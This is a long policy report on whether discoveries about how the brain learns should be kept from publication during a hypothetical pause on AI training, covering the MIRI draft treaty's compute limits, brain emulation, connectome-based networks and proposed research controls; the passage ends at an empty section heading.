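# Restricting the Publication of Brain Learning-Algorithm Discoveries During a Pause on AI Development

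## Background: a pause on AI, brain emulation and the brain's learning rules

A pause on AI development is an enforced halt on training AI systems beyond a set level of capability or computation. A whole brain emulation, or emulation, is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. Some people who worry about advanced AI want a pause and would use the time to build emulations. But emulation research might reveal how the cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, learns from experience. AI developers could copy that method, so they might learn how to train better systems even while the pause stopped them from training larger ones.

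One response would be to restrict the publication of such findings while the pause lasted. As of December 2026, no pause is in force and no government or international body restricts publication in this way, so for now the subject is contingency planning.

### What a pause would halt

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI far smarter than people could wipe out humanity, published a full draft of a treaty to pause AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to enforce the treaty.

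The draft sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations (a trillion trillion). Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval in advance, inspectors would check their code and data, and the coalition could monitor the run. Below 10²², anyone may train freely. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10²³, to prevent developers from getting around the ban by continuing to train an old model.

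These are low limits. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would put it over the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals with a numerical ban, including the MIRI draft. The other three set the limit higher, at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The MIRI draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip that the draft uses as its unit) to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

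A limit on computation weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit could, after two years, match one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ operations at the start, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. For this reason, the draft restricts some AI research as well as training. A discovery about the brain that reduced the computation needed for training would weaken the limit in the same way, and it could come from people who do no AI research.

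Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Support for slowing AI development grew somewhat in 2026. In June the AI developer Anthropic suggested a global pause on building the most powerful systems, and warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead (The Straits Times, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*, 2026). By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Policymakers, though, were still stuck on how to manage safety and innovation together (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, 2026).

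It is also unclear how long a pause would last. The MIRI draft allows for decades, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a pause between two rival countries, suggests that cooperation could fail much sooner. Computing power keeps growing while training is paused, so with each month that passes, a country that cheats in secret would need less time to reach the existing frontier of AI, and its rival would have less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both carry out matched safety research that each can verify. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the problem looks hard to avoid unless the treaty also limits the growth of computing power.

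### Whole brain emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation, which reproduces the original's outputs by any means, from emulation, which reproduces them through the same internal causes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it was absent.

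Building a brain emulation takes recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its neurons and their connections (called a connectome), and a computer model that combines the two. Researchers have had a connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, for nearly four decades. Yet the best recordings capture only about half of those neurons in a worm held still, and less than a third in one that moves freely, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Worm models can crawl but cannot learn, and nobody has faithfully emulated even the worm. For the fruit fly, Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) announced a complete map of the male's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A 2024 model built on an earlier fly map reproduced feeding and grooming responses, with most of the virtual brain silenced. The mouse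 brain has about 70 million neurons, but the largest piece that has been densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and detailed models cover only regions of the brain.

Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of progress in brain emulation. When the male fly map came out, people posted videos of "fly brains" playing video games. Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that most of those with available code do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, describes a test in which a group at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked like a real one, even though the combined model had no biological meaning.

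### Why continue during a pause?

Many of the reasons for building brain emulations have nothing to do with AI. Zanichelli and colleagues mention learning how perception and memory work, and testing treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness faster. The argument relevant to a pause is that emulation might be a safer route to greater-than-human intelligence than training a system from scratch, because an emulated person would have human values from the start.

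People close to the pause debate take brain emulation seriously. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about one emulation plan, included Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the field's 2008 roadmap, and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* holds that a true human emulation would be very helpful, and objects only that partial results would come first and contribute to AI development. Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI, but is now less certain that it would reduce them.

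A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, is more sceptical still. It estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. In open competition, purpose-built AI would arrive earlier and do the same work for far less. Nearly all the value of emulation therefore depends on one scenario, in which emulations do reduce the danger and a global moratorium holds long enough for them to mature. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle and, if they are, a 10% chance that geopolitics permits a moratorium, for a combined chance of 1%. Both inputs are guesses, but they explain why the case for emulation and the case for a pause tend to be made together.

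According to the memo, speed matters little if the moratorium is stable, because emulations arrive eventually, or if it is about to collapse, because they come too late anyway. If the moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month and emulations take *T* months to build, finishing Δ months sooner raises the chance of finishing before the collapse by roughly *h*Δe^(−*hT*). This gain is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, which means the moratorium's expected length equals the building time. With *T* at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, the largest gain is about 0.9 percentage points. The same formula approximates how much a publication rule would lower that chance if it delayed emulations by Δ months.

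The 12-month figure is for a world where AI as capable as people already exists and does much of the research. The MIRI draft treaty is meant to stop AI development before that point. Under such a treaty, emulation research would move at closer to its present pace, with help from existing AI models. Schons's optimistic estimate for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, but this could slip by 20 to 50 years. Publication controls might therefore have to last for decades, far longer than the pause lasts in Gan's example.

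The draft treaty defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, so the definition would also cover a human emulation, which would do all three. Ten thousand H100s could pass 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day. The draft does not settle whether an emulation that learns as it runs counts as a training run, although it lets the treaty's technical body grant exemptions. Anyone who wants human emulation to go ahead under a pause would be wise to have an exemption written into the treaty. The training limits would hardly affect the earlier work of recording and mapping brains, which happens mostly in laboratories.

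### Learning rules, architecture and contents

According to the memo, most existing brain models run with fixed connections. They can process information for seconds or minutes, but they cannot form memories. Schons writes that any viable emulation must include changes in wiring caused by activity. So an emulation programme has to work out how brains learn.

A learning rule states how the strength of a connection changes with activity and feedback. The classic example takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb. A connection grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together:

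change = rate × input × output

Take a single connection of strength 0.5, an input of 1 and a rate of 0.1, and let the output be the strength times the input. The change is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the strength rises to 0.55. An error-driven rule uses one more piece of information, a target for the output:

change = rate × input × (target − output)

With a target of 0.2, the same connection changes by 0.1 × 1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.03, and its strength falls to 0.47. Repeating the same input gives:

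| Updates | Strength, Hebbian | Strength, error-driven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.470 |
| 2 | 0.605 | 0.443 |
| 10 | 1.297 | 0.305 |

The Hebbian connection keeps growing by a tenth each time, indefinitely, because its rule does not take error into account, whereas the error-driven connection closes a tenth of the remaining gap each time and settles at the target.

When a person reaches for a cup and misses, the brain learns of the error only after signals have passed through long chains of neurons between eye and hand. Some of the connections along the way were too strong and others too weak, and the brain has to change the right ones among its roughly 170 trillion. This is the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error, layer by layer, and calculates how much each connection contributed. The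 calculation uses the strengths of connections further along the chain, but a living neuron has only the signals that reach it and seems to have no access to those strengths. Neuroscientists do not know how the cortex solves this problem.

It is also unclear whether the answer is close. According to the memo, nobody has yet tried to work out the full rules for even one type of neuron. It estimates that a million suitable measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but does not say which number would be enough. Mapping has begun to produce results in simpler circuits, however. Januszewski and Jain report that a team led by Columbia University combined a connectome of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to produce the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date. The team published the work in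 *Nature*, where any AI developer can read it. The circuit resembles the cerebellum rather than the cortex, so the model does not settle how the cortex learns.

An architectural principle is a general pattern in how brain circuits are arranged that engineers could copy in an artificial network. For example, the wiring of the fly's compound eye repeats in tiles, and Mineault compares it to a convolutional network, a standard image-recognition design that applies the same small filter across a whole picture. Researchers can describe such a pattern without describing how connections change.

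The contents of a brain are what it has learned, such as a face, a street or how to ride a bicycle. They lie largely in the pattern and strength of its connections, and the memo compares reading them out to knowing the weights of an artificial network. Contents differ from person to person, but the memo suggests that the rules by which connections change are mostly the same in everyone. A laboratory that worked out these rules in one set of brains would therefore have learned something about everyone's. That generality would make a learning rule useful to an AI developer. The rule might fit into a few lines of mathematics, or take many more if molecular detail matters as much as the memo's author suspects.

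A person's scanned memories would raise privacy questions long before they helped anyone train an AI system, but a learning rule or an architectural principle of the brain doesn't belong to any particular person, and its publication can't be undone. If a laboratory found one during a pause, who would be allowed to publish it, and who would decide?

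## Estimating how much a brain finding would help AI developers

Restricting publication would somewhat hinder both emulation research and neuroscience, so it makes sense only if brain findings would help AI developers a lot. Nobody has measured how much they would help. The 2026 forum post that calls emulation research net harmful gives the fullest argument that they would help a lot. The evidence against this is that there are few recorded examples of AI borrowing from neuroscience in recent decades.

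### Why partial results might be dangerous

The post's author would welcome a true human emulation but worries about the intermediate steps. Researchers would first produce partial emulations, which reproduce only some parts or functions of a brain, or the knowledge needed to build them. Partial emulations that amounted to real progress would be powerful, and AI developers would be best placed to use them. On this argument, emulation research does harm until it succeeds almost completely. The author estimates that the research is harmful when between 5% and 95% of the problems have been solved, and expects most projects that make progress to end in that range.

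The claim that progress will come in steps depends on some problems being harder than others. A mouse brain is far smaller than a human one, some regions are easier to reach than others, and a neuron's electrical signals are easier to study than the changes in gene activity that alter it over hours. The methods for each also improve at different rates. The author thinks it very unlikely that a team would spend 95% of its effort building a scanner, with no brain data to show for it, and then get all the data at once. The field's plans also support the claim, since Zanichelli and colleagues want to emulate small animals first and then use what they learn to infer measurements that nobody can make in larger brains.

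With a scanner good enough to record every atom, a team could copy a brain and run it without learning how it works. No such scanner exists, and the author argues that practical proposals for making emulation easier all move away from pure copying. They involve testing models of single neurons, or using machine learning to fill in what the recordings miss. The author thinks filling gaps with machine learning makes things worse, because training finds whatever works, which need not be what a human brain does. The model can therefore become more capable without becoming more human. A secret project might hide the intermediate steps, but the author doubts that one could reach an emulation without leaks.

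Partial emulations would come before whole ones almost by definition, since anyone who can copy a whole brain could have copied a piece of cortex some time earlier. But the category is very broad. It includes an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron, and even the tools for making one. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's algorithms bear on advanced AI, agreed with most of the post but objected to this breadth. He would rather ask what a particular result is and what it enables. Anyone designing a control will need to ask the same thing, because "partial emulation" covers both harmless and dangerous work.

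The safest partial emulations are also the least useful. For example, a laboratory could reproduce only the fast electrical signals of a brain and leave its connections fixed, as most existing brain models do. The result might behave like the original for 30 seconds or a minute, and the author guesses that it would be about as useful as a current language model, which people already have.

The claim that useful partial emulations would be powerful is the weakest part of the argument. The author imagines somebody making an emulated mouse brain's cortex many times larger and training the result as an AI system. One commenter doubted that a neuron-by-neuron copy would teach anyone much about intelligence. AI researchers can already read every internal signal in an artificial network but still do not understand how it works. Byrnes argued that a copy without understanding would also be hopelessly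 slow. He pointed out that even the fastest modern computer cannot run *Pong*, a 1972 video game, in real time if it has to simulate every transistor.

The computing requirements support his view, at least under a pause. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over a thousand times as many as a mouse brain. If the computing needed is proportional to the number of neurons, the 2026 memo's figure of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s for a human emulation implies 8 to 33 for a mouse, which is close to the 16-chip threshold in the MIRI draft treaty. Scaling the mouse emulation up to human size would take thousands of chips, and the draft would put all of them in monitored facilities. A faithful model of brain tissue would therefore be hard to exploit in secret, much harder than a learning rule that fits into a few lines of mathematics.

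The remaining claim is that AI developers would be the ones to benefit. They have the staff, hardware and money to try out ideas quickly. The author also points out that some research meant to make AI safer ended up making it more capable. Few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI lately, which the author explains by saying that brain research has not progressed far enough to offer much worth taking. This may be right, but it is hard to test, because the record would look the same if brain findings were of little use to AI.

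The commenter who doubted the value of a neuron-by-neuron copy also thought the concern was mostly moot. They argued that nobody could use the findings if governments banned AI research, and that without a ban AI companies would reach the same capabilities anyway. The author replied that theoretical and small-scale work, which inspectors can hardly track, erodes a pause, and that emulation research would add to that work. The author seems right, because a ban on large training runs does not stop anyone from having ideas or trying them on a small computer. The commenter's objection is much stronger if there is no pause.

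The argument targets research that aims at human emulation. Its author, who disclaims any expertise in neuroscience, thinks ordinary brain research is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon, and so gives little support to controls on neuroscience as a whole. The argument also addresses the direction of a finding's effect on AI development but not its size, so a finding that saved AI developers a week of work would satisfy most of the premises.

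### The cortex and the drives

Byrnes offers a more useful way to sort findings, by brain region. In his theory, the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem mostly do other things, and they contain the circuits behind innate drives such as hunger and the need for company. He hopes researchers will work out the drives first and the cortex's learning algorithm much later.

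His reason concerns alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals people could accept. If researchers understood the cortex first, developers could build systems that learned as people do without knowing how to give them anything like compassion. Understanding the drives first would make that knowledge available by the time developers needed it. An essay in *NeuroAI*, a collection from the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter on the overlap between neuroscience and AI, makes the related safety point that in biological brains, a small set of wants has lasting control over a much larger cognitive system.

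According to Byrnes, neuroscience is working in the opposite order. Nearly all of the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The cortex is also easier to understand than the drives because it is fairly uniform, so someone who understood how one patch learns would understand much of the rest. The drives depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function. Byrnes estimates that researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate 3,000 groups would take three centuries.

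He therefore wants more connectomes, and thinks they would speed up work on the drives without revealing much about how the cortex learns. In the cortex, a connectome mostly records what an animal has learned, and gives only indirect evidence of the rule that produced the connections. For example, it would show a connection strength of 0.305 whether an error-driven rule had lowered it from 0.5 or a Hebbian rule had raised it from about 0.118. Either rule could do this in ten updates with a constant input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, if the error-driven rule had a target of 0.2.

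Byrnes makes a similar point about memories and skills. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, and decoding what an animal knows would not reveal the algorithm it uses to work out something new, which is the finding he fears.

Maps can show more than this when researchers combine them with other measurements. The model of learning in the elephantnose fish came from such a combination, and the circuit it describes resembles the cerebellum, which Byrnes counts among the learning systems. So connectomes can sometimes help reveal how a brain learns. Byrnes expects further maps to help slightly with understanding the cortex, though much more with understanding the drives.

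He also thinks that most of what a map could reveal about the cortex is already public. Neuroscientists have written perhaps hundreds of thousands of papers on its structure. They have also published atlases of gene activity for the cell types of the mouse cortex, and a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of it. He doubts that a whole-brain connectome would reveal anything about a patch of cortex that some laboratory with a small grant had not measured long before. If he is right, what is missing is an idea that makes sense of the existing data, and finding it might require no new experiment. A publication control would then have little to withhold until someone had the idea, and the finding to be restricted might be a short theoretical paper by someone with no connection to an emulation project.

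The post's author is less confident that anyone can separate the safe work from the dangerous. A project to map a whole brain would include the cortex, and human cortex may differ from mouse cortex in ways that would suggest new methods for AI. The author also distrusts the people who would judge which work is safe. Funders have backed AI safety projects that they expected to do a little harm and a lot of good, and the author thinks the results were bad. Some projects may be worth funding, but funders who can't tell which ones should spend their money elsewhere.

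Byrnes and the author disagree less about drives. Byrnes argues that work on what an AI system should want is rarely needed to build a powerful one, so publishing it gives developers little help. The author agrees that such work sounds safe to publish, but suspects that it is safe because it doesn't address the core of intelligence, and that it therefore won't solve alignment either. Neither gives a strong reason to keep a finding about the hypothalamus secret, whether or not it would make AI safer.

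### What AI has taken from neuroscience

AI owes its basic ideas to the study of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a logic gate. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that learning happens at synapses, the junctions where neurons connect. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt turned the McCulloch-Pitts model into the perceptron, a machine that could learn. Interest in neural networks collapsed for a time after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed the limits of single-layer perceptrons in 1969. According to The Transmitter, synapses that follow Hebb's learning rule were central to Hopfield networks, an influential model of the 1980s. Today's networks still learn by changing the strengths of their connections.

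Research on vision also contributed to AI, but only after decades. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out how cells in the visual cortex respond to simple features and combine them into more complex ones. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network on this plan in 1980, and Yann LeCun and others later developed it into the convolutional network. It took more years for these networks to become widely useful. AI research is now much larger and faster, so developers would probably put a new finding to use sooner.

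Sometimes AI researchers had an idea before neuroscientists found it in the brain. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the gap between the reward it predicted and the reward it got. In the 1990s, neuroscientists recognised the same pattern in the firing of dopamine neurons. The finding was major for neuroscience and reassuring for AI researchers, but AI researchers already had the method.

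The best source on the recent record is a citation analysis by Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra, *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026). It finds that the connection between the fields is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly borrow tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers borrow from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte writes that the machinery behind AI's recent achievements owes surprisingly little to neuroscience. This evidence suggests that AI researchers mostly draw on old findings that are already in textbooks, whereas a publication control would apply to new ones.

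The Transmitter also published two commentaries defending neuroscience's influence on AI. One argues that citation counts may underestimate this influence, and that it can also be traced through the people who carried ideas between the fields. The other argues that the growing number of brain-inspired AI papers is itself a sign of substantial influence, and that many design choices in current AI tools resemble supposed properties of the brain. A resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, since engineers may reach the same design independently. The point about people is more troubling for publication restrictions, because a neuroscientist who joins an AI company brings everything she knows, published or not.

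David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and has also held an academic post at Stanford. His interview in The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), traces how neuroscience and AI diverged and where they might still meet. The magazine's caption suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have secrets to offer AI in the long term. A pause lasting decades would leave time for any such contributions from neuroscience.

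### Networks built from the fly's wiring

The public fly connectomes allow a more direct test, because anyone can build their wiring into an artificial network and see whether it helps. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a project called ConnectomeX. Its image classifier, FlyVision, copies some general patterns from the fly's visual system but not the exact wiring.

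One of these patterns is a split between ON and OFF channels. For each point in the image, the network subtracts the average brightness of the surroundings. If the point has a brightness of 0.7 and its surroundings average 0.5, the ON channel receives 0.2 and the OFF channel receives nothing. If the point is darker than its surroundings, the OFF channel receives the difference. The signals then pass through three stages that feed some of the network's output back in and mix information between groups of units. Li and colleagues trained the whole network with standard methods.

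They compared it with ResNet18, a small image classifier whose design dates from 2015, on ImageNet, a standard test in which a system sorts photographs into 1,000 categories:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Parameters | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyVision Base | 60.79% | 1.8 million | 6.6 billion |
| FlyVision Large | 66.25% | 3.7 million | 14.8 billion |
| ResNet18 | 69.25% | 11.7 million | 3.6 billion |

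FlyVision Large has about a third as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as ResNet18, but it uses four times as many operations per image and is three percentage points less accurate. A later variant reached 66.53% accuracy. The small parameter count might help someone run the network on a device with little memory, but it would not help anyone get around a pause, because the proposed limits are on the number of operations.

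Training these networks took very little computation by the standards of a pause. Li and colleagues scheduled training to go through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images 90 times. If the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, training took about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations for FlyVision Large and about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ for ResNet18. The larger figure is about 1/2,000 of the level at which the MIRI draft would begin to require approval. Such experiments could continue throughout a pause unless the limits on research covered them.

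FlyVision did better on chest X-rays, where the Base version reached 92.60% against 91.56% for ResNet18, with about an eighth of the parameters and a third of the operations. It ran fewer feedback steps in that test, so it does not always need as much computation as it did on ImageNet. On photographs of skin disease, however, the best version reached 63.78% against 66.19%.

Nobody knows yet how much of this is due to the fly. Neuroscientists knew about ON and OFF channels decades before anyone had a fly connectome, and many artificial networks use feedback. Li and colleagues suggest changing each feature separately while holding the number of parameters and the training effort constant. Until someone does this, ConnectomeX is only weak evidence that ideas from connectomes help engineers much, though it is good evidence that engineers will search public connectomes for them.

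Other researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the wiring, usually by comparing the real connectome with a scrambled one. If neuron A connects to B and C connects to D, scrambling connects A to D and C to B instead. Every neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs, but after enough swaps the larger pattern is gone. If the real network learns better than the scrambled one, the pattern probably matters.

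*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) used this method to re-examine an apparent advantage of the fly's visual wiring. The initial comparison favoured the real network over a random one because both started from settings taken from a network already trained on the real wiring. When both started from the same random settings, the real network's early lead in learning disappeared. The random network had also matched the connectome only in overall features such as size. When Dhiman scrambled the connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, the real network's apparent advantage in activity also disappeared.

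Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, found that a network with a fly's wiring did much better than scrambled versions on other tasks. They used the connectome of the male fly's central nervous system, discarded the measured connection strengths and trained new ones for its 25.6 million connections. The network learned to add whole numbers with sums of up to 100. On problems it had not seen, it averaged 92.77%, against 67.93% for the scrambled versions. In a separate task, it had to match short descriptions to touches and movements of a fly's legs, in the right order. It scored 61.59%, compared with 44.17% for the scrambled versions and about 17% for guessing.

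This is better evidence that a brain's wiring contains something reusable. But only four training runs used the real wiring for addition, and their scores varied widely, with the lowest at 78.79%. In the language task, a conventional network with about as many parameters scored 8.72%, which is below chance, so it was a weak comparison. A network with 25.6 million adjustable connections that sometimes gets two-digit addition wrong is also of little practical use to an AI company.

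In the real connectome, about 30% of connections run between neurons that also connect in the opposite direction. Scrambling reduced this to about 0.5%. Cho and colleagues suggest testing against scrambled networks that preserve these two-way connections. If those performed as well as the real connectome, the useful finding would be how often connections run both ways. An AI developer could use that fact without the map, so a laboratory that withheld its map but mentioned the fact in a talk would still have given developers the useful finding.

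### What a cortical learning rule would have to beat

All these fly networks learned by conventional training. They test architectural principles, while the post's author and Byrnes worry most about how the cortex learns. The standard for a learning rule is different, since it would need to beat backpropagation.

A discovery about the brain can be very important for neuroscience but almost useless to AI developers. For example, much of the research on biological learning is about how neurons could approximate backpropagation using only the signals that reach them. If neuroscientists found that the cortex does this, they would have solved the credit assignment problem, but AI developers would gain only a less exact version of an algorithm they already have.

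A learning rule that needed only nearby signals might matter even if it didn't beat backpropagation on a benchmark. It could let computers train different parts of a network with less communication between them, which might make it easier to spread a forbidden training run over many small sites during a pause. A reviewer who looked only at benchmark results would miss this.

The greater danger would be a learning rule that needed far less data. People learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model, and Duarte notes that artificial systems have yet to match the brain's efficiency and flexibility. If a new rule needed a tenth of the examples and the same number of operations per example, training would take a tenth of the operations. A run that would otherwise take 9 × 10²⁴ operations would then take 9 × 10²³, which is under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴.

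But the learning rule may not account for most of that efficiency. A child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and has a body to explore with and people who respond. An essay in The Transmitter's collection argues that the body inevitably shapes how the brain works, and that the design of artificial networks should take this into account. If so, a developer who copied the rule alone might get only a small part of the benefit.

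### Who is looking for the algorithm

Some well-funded organisations are betting that studying the cortex can help improve AI. The post's author cites Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding. One of its neuroscientists has said that it wants to collect data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". According to the post, Astera Neuro has a similar plan and similar funding.

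The money is strong evidence of intent. It shows that people beyond internet forums take the supposed path from brain research to AI seriously, and that a relevant finding would have an eager audience. It is weak evidence about results, because investors pay for a chance of success and the amount they invest is a poor guide to how large that chance is. The post's case against emulation research cites no AI system that owes its performance to Flourish.

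Flourish also complicates the estimate for emulation research. If a company was about to find the cortex's algorithm, an emulation laboratory that published it first would bring the danger forward, perhaps by months, rather than create it. The author accepts a version of this argument for the case where Flourish or another group has already worked out the dangerous algorithms but has not yet built a powerful AI from them. An emulation project could then add little dangerous information, and a race to finish the emulation could be worthwhile.

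A private company can use what it finds without publishing it. A restriction on publication would keep the discovery from rivals, which the company might want anyway, but its own engineers could still use it. To stop them, a pause would also have to restrict using the finding in AI research. The MIRI draft already restricts some AI research, but it would need careful wording to cover a company that described its work as neuroscience.

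MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) is an older case. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up the programme to map part of the mouse cortex and use the results to improve machine learning. The programme produced the map of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and recordings of activity from many of the same neurons. The data are public.

The programme succeeded as neuroscience, but its effect on AI is much harder to see. Byrnes cites the data as a reason to think that another cortical map would add little, and the post's author concedes that the existence of such a map is "some kind of argument" against the danger. In their exchange, neither names an AI system that works better because of the map. This is one of the few cases where a funder with AI in mind paid for cortical data and then released them to everyone, so the absence of an obvious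 benefit is some evidence that such data do little for AI developers. That evidence is limited, because the map covers a tiny part of one animal's brain at one moment, and whoever eventually understands the cortex may still find it useful.

The evidence suggests that most brain findings would help AI developers little or not at all, but that a few might help them a great deal. A new connectome or a detailed model of brain tissue seems unlikely to be one of those few. A compact account of how the cortex learns from little data could be, though nobody has shown that such an account exists. The average usefulness of neuroscience findings would therefore be a poor guide for judging a particular paper.

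A reviewer would learn more about a particular finding from an experiment. Engineers could build the finding into a network and train it alongside a well-tuned conventional one, using the same data and effort for both, then count the operations each needed to reach the same score. Dhiman's results show how easily an unfair comparison can create an apparent advantage. The engineers would also have to repeat the test at several sizes, because a method that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one, or the reverse. The largest sizes matter most, but a pause would forbid them. If the test succeeded, the engineers would also have written the program that the control was meant to keep from AI developers.

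## Defining which findings are restricted

Engineers cannot test every neuroscience paper in this way, so a publication control needs a written definition that lets most neuroscientists see, without running an experiment, that the control does not apply to them. No law or treaty contains such a definition for brain research. The closest text is Article VIII of the MIRI draft treaty, which restricts AI research.

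### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues wrote the article to cover only research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation it needs. It also lists training methods that work outside monitored facilities or get around the limits on computation, and advances in making or designing AI chips. A learning rule that needed far less data could count as a better training method, and one that needed only nearby signals could help developers train outside monitored facilities.

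A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would class all this research as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research, and the treaty would forbid them to assist or share it, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing. If the division banned work on a particular cortical learning rule, a professor who explained the rule in a lecture would be sharing banned research, as would a journal that printed it.

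Neither class suits an emulation programme. If the division banned work on a learning rule, the laboratory that found the rule could no longer use it to build an emulation. If the division only controlled the work, the laboratory could continue, but it could also publish, because the ban on publishing covers only banned research and the draft does not require review before publication. Allowing emulation to continue while keeping its most sensitive results private would require a third class, for research that is allowed but whose results may not be published.

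The article exempts research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots built for particular tasks, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. A medical purpose alone would therefore not exempt a study of how the cortex relearns movement after a stroke if the study revealed a general learning rule.

In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues include connectomics and brain-inspired AI among the fields the treaty could restrict later, if work in them seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. They also argue that far more efficient algorithms probably exist, because current AI needs much more data than people do. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the technical body could update most definitions without a formal amendment, but members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, could veto its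 decisions. The treaty could therefore come to cover brain research fairly quickly if both countries wanted it to.

Adding connectomics as a whole to the restricted fields would be a mistake, because the treaty would restrict a map of the mouse brain but not an experiment that measured learning at individual connections, even though the experiment is more likely to reveal a learning rule.

Article VIII also gives no figures for "significantly" or "dramatically". The division could answer questions about which findings are restricted and revise the boundary as AI changed, but a neuroscientist could not tell from the text alone whether a paper was restricted. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and hope that the limits will do negligible damage outside AI. That would be harder to achieve if the limits covered neuroscience.

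### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most sweeping AI bill before the US Congress would probably not restrict papers about the brain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and, as Stan (2026) explained in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.

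*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a further proposed ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

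These prohibitions apply to systems, and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, does not mention publication. A researcher would therefore most likely remain free to publish a paper about synapses. The bill might cover a working program based on the paper if the program had one of the listed traits.

The bill could be a bigger problem for emulation itself. In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes any AI system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which a successful human emulation would do. Stan and Cappelletti both say the introduced bill covers systems that exceed human performance. That wording might exclude an emulation of ordinary ability, but perhaps not one running at ten times the speed of the original brain.

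### Subject, purpose, form or effect

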